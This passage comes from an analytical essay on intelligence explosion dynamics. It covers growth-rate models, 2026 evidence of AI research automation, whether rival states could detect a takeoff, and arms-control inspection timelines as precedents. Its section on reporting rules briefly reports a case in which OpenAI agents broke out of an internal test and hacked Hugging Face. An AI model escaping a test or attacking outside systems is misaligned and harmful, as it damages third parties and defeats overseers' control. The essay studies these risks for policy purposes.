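Luuk bases a general argument against fast takeoff on this last friction. In his simulations, agents look for improvements by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents pick the most promising hypothesis more often, but each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that chooses well nine times in ten can outperform one that chooses well once in ten by at most a factor of nine. When Luuk makes every test take 100 times as long, even an agent that always chooses well needs about 95 times as long to finish.

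The ninefold limit follows from Luuk's assumption that his agents can't invent a cheaper test or replace ten poor experiments with one good one, though human scientists do both. He also accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. His argument is more persuasive about what happens after a takeoff, when a superintelligence would have to test new weapons or materials in the physical world.

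### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use a single number, *r*, the returns to research effort, to compare how fast the research workforce grows with how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. The acceleration lasts only as long as *r* stays above 1, which can't be forever, because AI will eventually run into physical limits.

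Their estimates come from a study by Ho and Whitfill, who used the history of three subfields of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but the uncertainty is considerable. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the evidence is also compatible with a loop that fades.

These estimates could be off for several reasons. Computing power grew quickly during the years Ho and Whitfill studied, and some gains they credit to better software may have depended on larger machines. That would make their *r* too high for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to more researchers, although many mediocre scientists may be no substitute for one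 very good one. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting authors listed on published papers.

To turn these returns into a timetable, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

Here *A* is software quality, meaning how much a company can get out of its chips, and *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ shows how much progress responds to extra labour, and β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, labour is itself a product of software, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting this in gives

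d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+λ−β),

where *c* is a constant. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the previous doubling. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about eight and a half of these doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, this takes about 17 months in total. Software would then make a year's worth of today's progress every five weeks, provided that nothing else slowed it.

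The result varies considerably across the range of estimates. With β at 1, an *r* of 1.2 would delay the tenfold pace to about month 31, and an *r* of 1.9 would bring it forward to about month 9.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works from the same family of equations and asks what happens further along the curve. Let *g* be the growth rate of software quality, (d*A*/d*t*)/*A*, and let *g*₀ be its value when AI takes over all the research. From the equation above, *g* equals *cA*^(λ−β). Differentiating this gives

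d*g*/d*t* = (λ−β)*g*²,

so the growth rate rises with its own square. The solution is

*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ / (1 − (λ−β)*g*₀*t*).

When *t* reaches 1/((λ−β)*g*₀), the denominator is zero and the formula gives infinite growth. The pace is ten times its starting value after 90% of that time and a hundred times after 99%.

The figures that Chan and colleagues use put the asymptote at about month 19. Rounding it to 20 makes the pattern easier to see:

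| Month | Pace compared with the start | Time to make a year's progress at the starting pace | Time left before the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 2× | 6 months | 10 months |
| 15 | 4× | 3 months | 5 months |
| 18 | 10× | 5 weeks | 2 months |
| 19.8 | 100× | under 4 days | 6 days |

Software progress accelerates fairly slowly for most of the 20 months. By month 18, software has made nearly four years' worth of progress at the starting pace, about two and a half times what it would have made without acceleration. It makes the same amount again in under another eight weeks. A six-week government review that began in month 0 would end with the pace up by about 7%, while one that began in month 18 would end with the pace at more than thirty times its starting value.

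The curve doesn't show when AI becomes superintelligent, because nobody knows how many doublings of software quality that would take, or whether doublings of this kind would be enough. If it took eight, a rival would have well over a year from the start of full automation. Eight more doublings would add only a couple of months, and progress during those months would be much faster.

The calculation also leaves out any jump in pace at the moment of full automation. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as companies have needed with mostly human researchers. A company that had just acquired the equivalent of millions of researchers would presumably start faster. The dates in the table vary inversely with *g*₀, so if automation immediately raised the pace fivefold, the asymptote would move from month 20 to month 4, and within two months the pace would be ten times what it was before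 the jump. This could make the takeoff fast by the standard of days to a few months. A jump that large is less likely because companies are automating research gradually, which should bring part of the speed-up earlier. The new researchers would also have to share limited computing power for their experiments.

The two papers use *r* for different quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both are above 1 when λ is larger than β, and both happen to be about 1.39 with the average values used here. They can be far apart for other values. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, the ratio would be 2 and the exponent 1.5.

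The papers also differ on λ. Ord follows the usual assumption that it can't exceed 1, because twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much. The average of 1.40 is above that limit. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress wouldn't accelerate. If λ were 1 and β fell enough to keep the ratio the same, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17. The 17-month figure is a useful illustration, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement when planning.

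### Why the pace can't rise without limit

Ord doubts that anyone expects infinite progress, and he treats an asymptote as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality at some earlier date. His correction concerns when that happens. The equation assumes that each gain immediately feeds into the next, but in practice each round of improvement takes a whole generation time.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite improvement, so there can be no asymptote, however large the improvements are. An equation that would produce an asymptote in continuous time may instead produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. An asymptote would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time.

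Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, they have completed infinitely many doublings. The example fails as a forecast because manufacturers can't design and produce a new kind of chip in an hour, even with very fast researchers.

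Real feedback loops have very different generation times. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades, while developing better methods for the main training of a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software scaffolding around itself in seconds. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon, since they change only a small part of what makes a system good at research. The slower loops may get faster, but each probably has a minimum generation time.

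The time needed to train each new system could strongly limit the pace. At today's pace, software quality improves by about 60% in three months. If companies had to train each new system from scratch for three months, every generation would need to be about a hundred times better than the last to sustain ten times that pace. With one-month generations, each would need to be between four and five times better. The last rows of the table, where the pace rises from ten to a hundred times its starting value in under two months, look even less plausible with generations of either length.

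In the scenario Ord finds plausible, growth starts out exponential at the speed of human research. Automation then shortens the generation time, and growth speeds up. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Eventually it levels off as the systems approach a ceiling. The ceiling might be the limit of what any intelligence can do, but it could be much lower, for example because of missing training data or weaknesses in the design of the AI that started the process. An explosion could therefore end before reaching superintelligence.

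A minimum generation time rules out infinitely fast progress, but that is only modestly reassuring for a government worried about its window to act, which could close long before progress got that fast. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring many of the same dangers. He also notes that recursion could produce larger jumps from one model to the next. With a long generation time, outsiders would face fewer surprises, but each could be bigger.

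### The evidence from 2026

By the autumn of 2026, companies had automated a good deal of their research without obviously setting off an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's figures show the quickest change. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. By Anthropic's estimate, the share of research and development that its model Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure may be off, but only a very large error in the ratings could explain the whole rise.

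Having Claude do 26% of research work may not speed research up much. If research needs all its parts in fixed proportions and Claude did its share instantly, research would run about 1.35 times as fast as before. At a share of 90%, it would run ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last tasks, which would also be the hardest to automate. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days.

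Direct estimates of the speed-up vary widely. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding about twice as fast at leading companies. An internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of four times, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low. These estimates are for coding, and a company that writes code twice as fast still has to wait for its experiments to run.

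Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and Google DeepMind attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

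The two statements don't necessarily conflict. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps to build its successors, which includes work that people direct. AI could contribute a lot to new models without changing the overall pace if each improvement was becoming harder to find. But he made his remark in an interview and gave no measurements, while the October report gave some. The case for a speed-up at Google DeepMind is weak, based on what it has published.

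Chan and colleagues conclude that automation hasn't yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close to that level. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, used to double about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled about every three. At that rate, AI could do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The acceleration may be temporary, however. Kokotajlo suggested in the AI Futures Project's 2025 post that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a training method, and wouldn't be able to keep expanding it at the same rate.

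A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* used a similar rate of 15 points a year, starting from a current level of 161. The update treats each tenfold increase in effective computing power (which counts better software as well as more chips) as adding a fixed number of points. A steady rise in the index therefore represents exponential growth in effective computing power, and an intelligence explosion would bend the line upwards.

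Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. The score was also 13 points above the level in the update, published less than six months before. At the old rate, that gain would have taken over ten months, so at face value the pace had about doubled. However, individual models often land above or below a trend, and the index can't show whether a jump came from automated research or from larger training runs.

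More data of this kind wouldn't fully settle the question. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no finite set of measurements can prove or rule out that growth is heading for an asymptote. A tenfold pace would still be easy to recognize, because the index would rise by about 150 points a year, with a jump as large as Fable 5.2's roughly every twelve days. The public scores showed nothing like that by early December 2026. But companies use new systems in their own research before releasing them, and an acceleration would begin there.

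## Could an outside state see it coming?

A government can't start deliberating about a rival's takeoff until it has a warning that one is happening or about to happen. The warning has to point to a particular project and be credible enough for leaders to take it seriously. It may come some time before the takeoff or long after it starts.

Suppose a takeoff needs twelve months to give the rival a decisive advantage. A government that learns of it five months in has at most seven months left. Had it learned six months before the start that the rival was preparing to hand its research over to AI, it would have had up to eighteen. A slow takeoff that nobody notices can therefore leave less time to deliberate than a fast one that spies detected in advance.

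### The case that outsiders would notice

Hendrycks thinks an outside state would have enough warning to act. In a post on X that Abecassis quotes in his essay for MIRI, Hendrycks wrote that a recursion would "likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

Oscar Delaney gives reasons for this view in an IAPS paper that collects arguments on both sides. An intelligence explosion would be rapid by historical standards, but rivals could probably detect its early stages, while a company was still scaling up its automated research. The computing power is concentrated in a few places, and American companies probably can't stop Chinese spies from following their technical work. An algorithmic breakthrough might still catch China unawares, but Delaney would find that surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

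Arnold, the main critic on this point, concedes in his essay for AI Frontiers that security at Western laboratories is "shockingly lax" and that Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which lets foreigners examine them. But he thinks American spies have the harder job, because the leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions.

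Some companies now publish data that a foreign agency would once have had to steal. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer released Anthropic's curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both men wanted to help companies agree on limits to the pace of development. Their disclosures help Beijing more than Washington, and either company could stop publishing just when its data became alarming.

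### Arnold's four problems

Arnold first objects that states would watch the wrong things. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang emphasise computing power, chips and data centres, though they also mention the professional activities of AI scientists. Arnold thinks new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph those.

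Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built the model for considerably less money than American companies were spending on their leading models, and with much less infrastructure. It said better algorithms were one of the reasons. The release shocked financial markets. He quotes *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and inferred that American intelligence agencies had not looked into DeepSeek deeply enough to warn them.

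That inference is a little shaky, since analysts may have known more than officials took in. But in one respect the case understates the danger. DeepSeek ended the surprise by publishing its model, whereas a state close to a decisive advantage would have strong reasons not to publish its own.

The second problem Arnold raises is speed. If progress comes in bursts, a laboratory could make and use a breakthrough before foreign analysts clearly understood it. He illustrates this with Bostrom's takeoff of minutes, hours or days, which is much faster than the forecasts in the previous section. The objection is weaker against a takeoff lasting a year or two, although a single burst within it could still happen too fast for an intelligence agency to follow.

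The third problem is that development is spread across many organisations. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on leading models, and several more in allied European countries, many with more than one site. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help once development becomes less centralised, but Arnold notes that these tools don't exist yet. His worry applies better to ideas than to a recursion at full scale, because any of those laboratories can come up with a clever algorithm, but only a few companies have enough chips to run millions of automated researchers.

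The last problem Arnold raises is that spying can itself cause a crisis. An agent who can tell whether a rival has begun a recursion can probably also copy the methods, and the victim can't know which the agent came to do. Each side therefore has good reason to tighten its secrecy. It also has a reason to spread false reports that understate its progress, to avoid provoking sabotage. The superpowers tolerated some spying on each other during the Cold War, but Arnold notes that botched missions occasionally came close to causing dangerous escalation.

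Arnold and Hendrycks are partly addressing different questions, because a state could look for any of three things: the capacity to run a recursion, signs that AI has taken over the research, or an acceleration in progress. The evidence for each is different and arrives at a different time.

### Data centres and computing power

Capacity is the easiest of these to see. A very large data centre takes a long time to build and uses a lot of electricity, so a foreign government can often learn of it well before anyone switches it on. But the building looks much the same whether the company is serving customers, training an ordinary product or running automated researchers. A state that treats capacity as proof of intent will raise false alarms, like the one Arnold imagines over a Chinese cloud service.

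A rival's lack of an enormous computing cluster might still suggest that it poses little threat, but Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 weakened that inference. It assumes that dangerous systems need enormous training runs, yet most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated the number. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

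An intelligence agency that had relied on those outside guesses would have overestimated how large a cluster a dangerous project needs. It might then have missed a warning by dismissing a smaller cluster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research into algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

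Nobody knows how quickly the minimum computing power is falling. The standard estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, is that the amount needed to reach a given level of capability in the first stage of training drops about threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual drop. At the threefold rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth of that in about two years. At the faster rates, this would happen in seven to ten months, and a government would have to keep lowering the size of cluster it worried about. These figures describe the computing power needed to catch up with existing models, so they are more useful for estimating how many projects a state must watch than for predicting which one will be first.

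backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the Anthropic disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan himself still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. The total stock of chips is therefore still worth watching. The size of any one training run tells an outsider much less than analysts used to assume.

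### How much of the research AI does

To tell whether recursive self-improvement has begun, a state has to find out how much of the AI research is being done by AI systems. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Outsiders have only the figures that companies choose to publish and what spies can steal.

In principle, this evidence could arrive before any speed-up, since automation would have to come first, but a state would have difficulty knowing when to react to it. Abecassis expects the boost that AI gives to researchers to rise smoothly, so no particular day marks the start of a recursion. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research that Claude carried out with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, but a foreign government could not have identified any one of those months as the time to act.

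When each month's report looks much like the one before, officials get used to a situation that would have alarmed them a year earlier, and they usually miss the warning. A developer could exploit this deliberately. Abecassis describes "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response.

False alarms would become common if a state set its red line earlier, at the point when a rival develops a model capable of automating research but hasn't yet put it to work. Abecassis points out that a model trained to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended that. Developers also can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a narrow task, and they can improve it considerably after training by giving it better tools and software. A red line based on capability would therefore cover ordinary commercial products.

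He also finds the original proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat is credible only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to do that.

Delaney argues that unclear lines can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if nobody ever responded. Delaney adds that a state can reveal where its limits are by starting with small acts of sabotage. These are reasonable points about deterring a rival, but they don't help a government work out whether the rival has passed its limit.

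Even people inside a company can be unsure whether a takeoff is coming. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed it, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR had a private version of the company's report and a large amount of internal data, but its review still came sixteen weeks after 15 July. In a takeoff lasting months, a delay that long could use up most of the time available to deliberate.

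### Is progress speeding up?

An actual acceleration in AI progress would be the most alarming sign and the hardest to explain away. It would also be the last to become clear, because analysts need several results to tell a new trend from one unusually good model.

The best-documented acceleration so far took a long time to identify. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the rate of progress on its capabilities index to April 2024, using data that include Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released nineteen months later in November 2025. Individual scores are also imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that range spans nearly six months of progress.

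Different measures can also give conflicting results. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an index built from machine-learning tasks showed no acceleration, unlike the other measures, possibly because models got only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training for. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

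Public tests also cover only the models that companies release. Kaplan's post included scores for three unreleased Anthropic models on the company's own version of the Epoch index. The table compares each with a model that Anthropic had released by the end of that month, using the scores that 机器之心 reports.

| Month in 2026 | Released model | Its score | Score of the unreleased model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
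| August | Claude Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

In September, Anthropic already had a model that scored higher than anything it had released by early December. Three pairs are too few to show that the gap will keep widening, and it may shrink with the next release. But the November gap of 6.9 points is large, equal to about three and a half months of progress at the rate Anthropic's released models improved between June and November, when they gained 9.5 points. If progress were ten times faster, a lag that long would hide almost three years of progress at the ordinary pace.

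METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much a well-placed observer could learn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

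The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A foreign intelligence service might steal the redacted evidence, but that wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, because according to METR much of it had several plausible interpretations.

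In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but somewhat more reassuring, and a government that relied on it would not have known how close to twofold the company thought the speedup was.

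Outside analysts who accept that Anthropic sped up disagree about whether they could have seen it from public information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump in ability and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. A commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, argued in November 2026 that Anthropic's public scores are enough to show the change.

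A rival deciding whether to be afraid would care more about the cause of the speed-up than its date. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. In the comment, nostalgebraist suggests a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. If so, the acceleration was a one-off gain from a training method, with no feedback loop behind it.

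Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Under this formula, a company that slightly more than doubles its research computing power raises the pace by about 40% with no change in labour. Two such increases in a row would roughly double the pace, so this is proportionally half of a doubling. If the pace doubled and a rival attributed all of it to automated research, the rival would be reacting largely to the purchase of more computers.

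The companies' internal measures don't resolve this. Pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than before, according to a METR analysis that 机器之心 describes, but scores on the capabilities index have not accelerated to match. Kaplan warns that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, compared with 149 for o3, so a spy who obtained only the loss figures would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

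A state that waits to measure an acceleration risks learning of it too late, while one that reacts to the first sign may misread the cause. In late 2026, misreading the cause was the more likely error, because a doubling is small enough to have ordinary explanations. The cause of a tenfold speed-up would be much clearer, but the state would have much less time to deliberate.

### What companies have to report

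Reporting rules could provide some of the missing evidence, but so far they provide little. Chan and colleagues, writing in autumn 2026, find that the mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 requires the largest developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's emergency services office. It doesn't require them to report what share of the research AI is doing or how fast progress is.

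The two American laws also use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model, so by Anthropic's account they may miss some very capable models. McCandlish cites a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He says the rules didn't cover the incident because they relied on this threshold alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

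Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and on how fast algorithms are improving. Those are close to the right measures for spotting a takeoff, but the reports would go to the developer's own government and to auditors. So would the findings of the independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. A rival state would have to steal this information unless the two states had agreed to share such reports or to accept inspections.

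### Setting the alarm

With evidence this ambiguous, a government has to decide how much is enough to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also flags more harmless projects. Unless the evidence improves, the government can't reduce false alarms without missing more threats.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government receives 100 worrying reports about different foreign AI projects, 10 of which are real threats. If it needs little evidence to treat a project as dangerous, it flags 9 of the 10 real threats and 27 of the 90 harmless projects. If it then demands stronger evidence, it flags only 5 real threats and 9 harmless projects. False alarms fall by two-thirds, but the government misses five real threats instead of one. Even then, 9 of its 14 alarms are false, because few of the reported projects are real threats.

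Arnold regards a missed warning as potentially existential, which argues for a low threshold for acting. But an unnecessary attack on a nuclear-armed state could be existential too, so this argument doesn't settle where the threshold should be. A rival that knows the threshold can also stay just below it, while one that doesn't may cross it by accident.

Waiting for more evidence also takes time. A government that waited until progress reached ten times its initial pace would rarely be wrong about whether the acceleration was real, but on the illustrative 20-month curve in the previous section, it would have only two months left before the asymptote.

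Evidence far too weak to justify an attack can be enough to begin a review, so the two can have different thresholds. If a government started its review when the pace had doubled and considered attacking only when the pace had quadrupled, it would have five months between the two on this curve, from month 10 to month 15. That assumes it could see the rival's progress as it happened. If its information were three and a half months old, as outsiders' knowledge of Anthropic's best model was in November 2026, it would see the doubling in month 13.5 and the quadrupling in month 18.5, when the true pace would be about thirteen times what it was at the start.

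## How long do deliberative brakes take?

The government in the last example had five months between starting a review and considering an attack, which is more than enough time for some deliberative brakes but too little for others. Arms-control treaties give inspectors a few days to get inside a suspicious site, while American officials in the 1960s spent about half a year on one study of whether to attack China's nuclear facilities. AI has no such procedures yet, so the durations below come from nuclear and chemical arms control, American law and past crises. They may not carry over to data centres.

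### Inspections, on paper and in practice

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The treaty's executive council can block the demand only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable for the steps that follow. The running total below assumes that the inspectors arrive after the minimum notice and that every later step takes as long as the treaty allows.

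| Step | Time limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The state learns which site is in question | At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | 0 |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after landing | 2 days |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after landing | 5 days |
| Inspectors finish | 84 hours after getting inside | 8½ days |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to their office | 11½ days, plus travel |

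The final report can come as late as 30 days after the inspection. The accusing state may learn something sooner, because it can send an observer who stays in contact with its embassy throughout.

Most of the five days before entry allow time to argue over the site's boundary. If the state has already declared the site as a chemical facility, the inspectors must reach it within 24 hours of landing, and for most of these sites the briefing before entry is limited to three hours. Declaring a site in advance therefore cuts the wait from five days to less than two.

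The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may cover equipment and log off computers, though it must then make a reasonable effort to show that it isn't hiding anything forbidden. This works fairly well at a chemical plant, where inspectors can also test the air and soil, but at a data centre the computers would hold nearly all the evidence.

No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a government would keep to the timetable. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls the idea "uncharted territory". The paper discusses the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, where a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder that killed about 43 people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites a week later without asking for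 a challenge inspection. Inspectors on a separate fact-finding mission reached Damascus the same day.

Nuclear inspectors can move faster. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol to their agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model text. The text requires the agency to give 24 hours' notice before visiting a location, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site for another reason. The agency must normally let the state explain itself first, but can skip that step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

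These short notice periods depend on a lot of earlier work. A state has 180 days after the protocol takes effect to declare its nuclear activities, including a map of each site and a description of every building on it. The protocol sets no deadline for settling a dispute if the state refuses to let inspectors in. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two places in Iran where it suspected old, undeclared nuclear work. Iran refused until late August, so inspections that require only 24 hours' notice were delayed by about seven months.

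The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was supposed to prevent such stalling. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, which endorsed the deal that July, sets out the procedure. After the IAEA asked for access to a suspicious site, it had 14 days to reach an arrangement with Iran. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight members had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five of the eight votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

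The total of 24 days leaves out some of the delay. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* explains that the IAEA first had to present its concerns and ask Iran for clarification. The deal set no time limit for this exchange, and the 14 days began only when the agency later requested access. According to INSS, an Israeli research institute, only the IAEA could start the process, so a government worried about a site had to wait for the agency's own judgement. If Iran had still refused on day 24, the other members' remedy was a separate dispute procedure, which could take about two more months to bring back UN sanctions.

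### Breakout time

American negotiators accepted a delay of 24 days because they thought Iran was much further than that from a bomb. They had designed the deal around a breakout time of about a year. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon if it stopped observing limits. At its simplest, it is a division:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ enrichment work done per year.

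Engineers measure uranium enrichment in separative work units. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. The deal left Iran with 5,060 working centrifuges at its main plant, each doing a little under one unit a year, which gives a breakout time of just over a year. A stock of partly enriched uranium would shorten this because some of the work would already be done, so the deal capped the stock too. Official estimates also allowed for Iran reinstalling centrifuges it had put in storage.

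In Iran's case, a 24-day dispute would have used up about 7% of a one-year window. Applied to AI, the same proportion would allow a brake of 12 days in a six-month window, four days in a two-month window and one day in a two-week window. Twelve days is about as long as a challenge inspection. A government need not keep to 7%, and one that feared war more than it feared its rival might well spend half its window on checking. But a brake lasting weeks was acceptable in Iran's case only because the window was so much longer.

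Calculating a breakout time is much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs. Nobody has a comparable figure for superintelligence, and AI would improve at an increasing rate during a takeoff. A government could still estimate a range, but it might run from weeks to years.

Breakout times can also change after negotiators have settled on a procedure. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then built better centrifuges and enriched far beyond the agreed limits. By May 2025, American military intelligence put its breakout time at probably less than a week. An access dispute lasting 24 days would by then have been more than three times as long as the period it was meant to protect. (Iran would still have needed months or more to turn the uranium into a usable weapon, so the last chance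 to stop it would have come later.)

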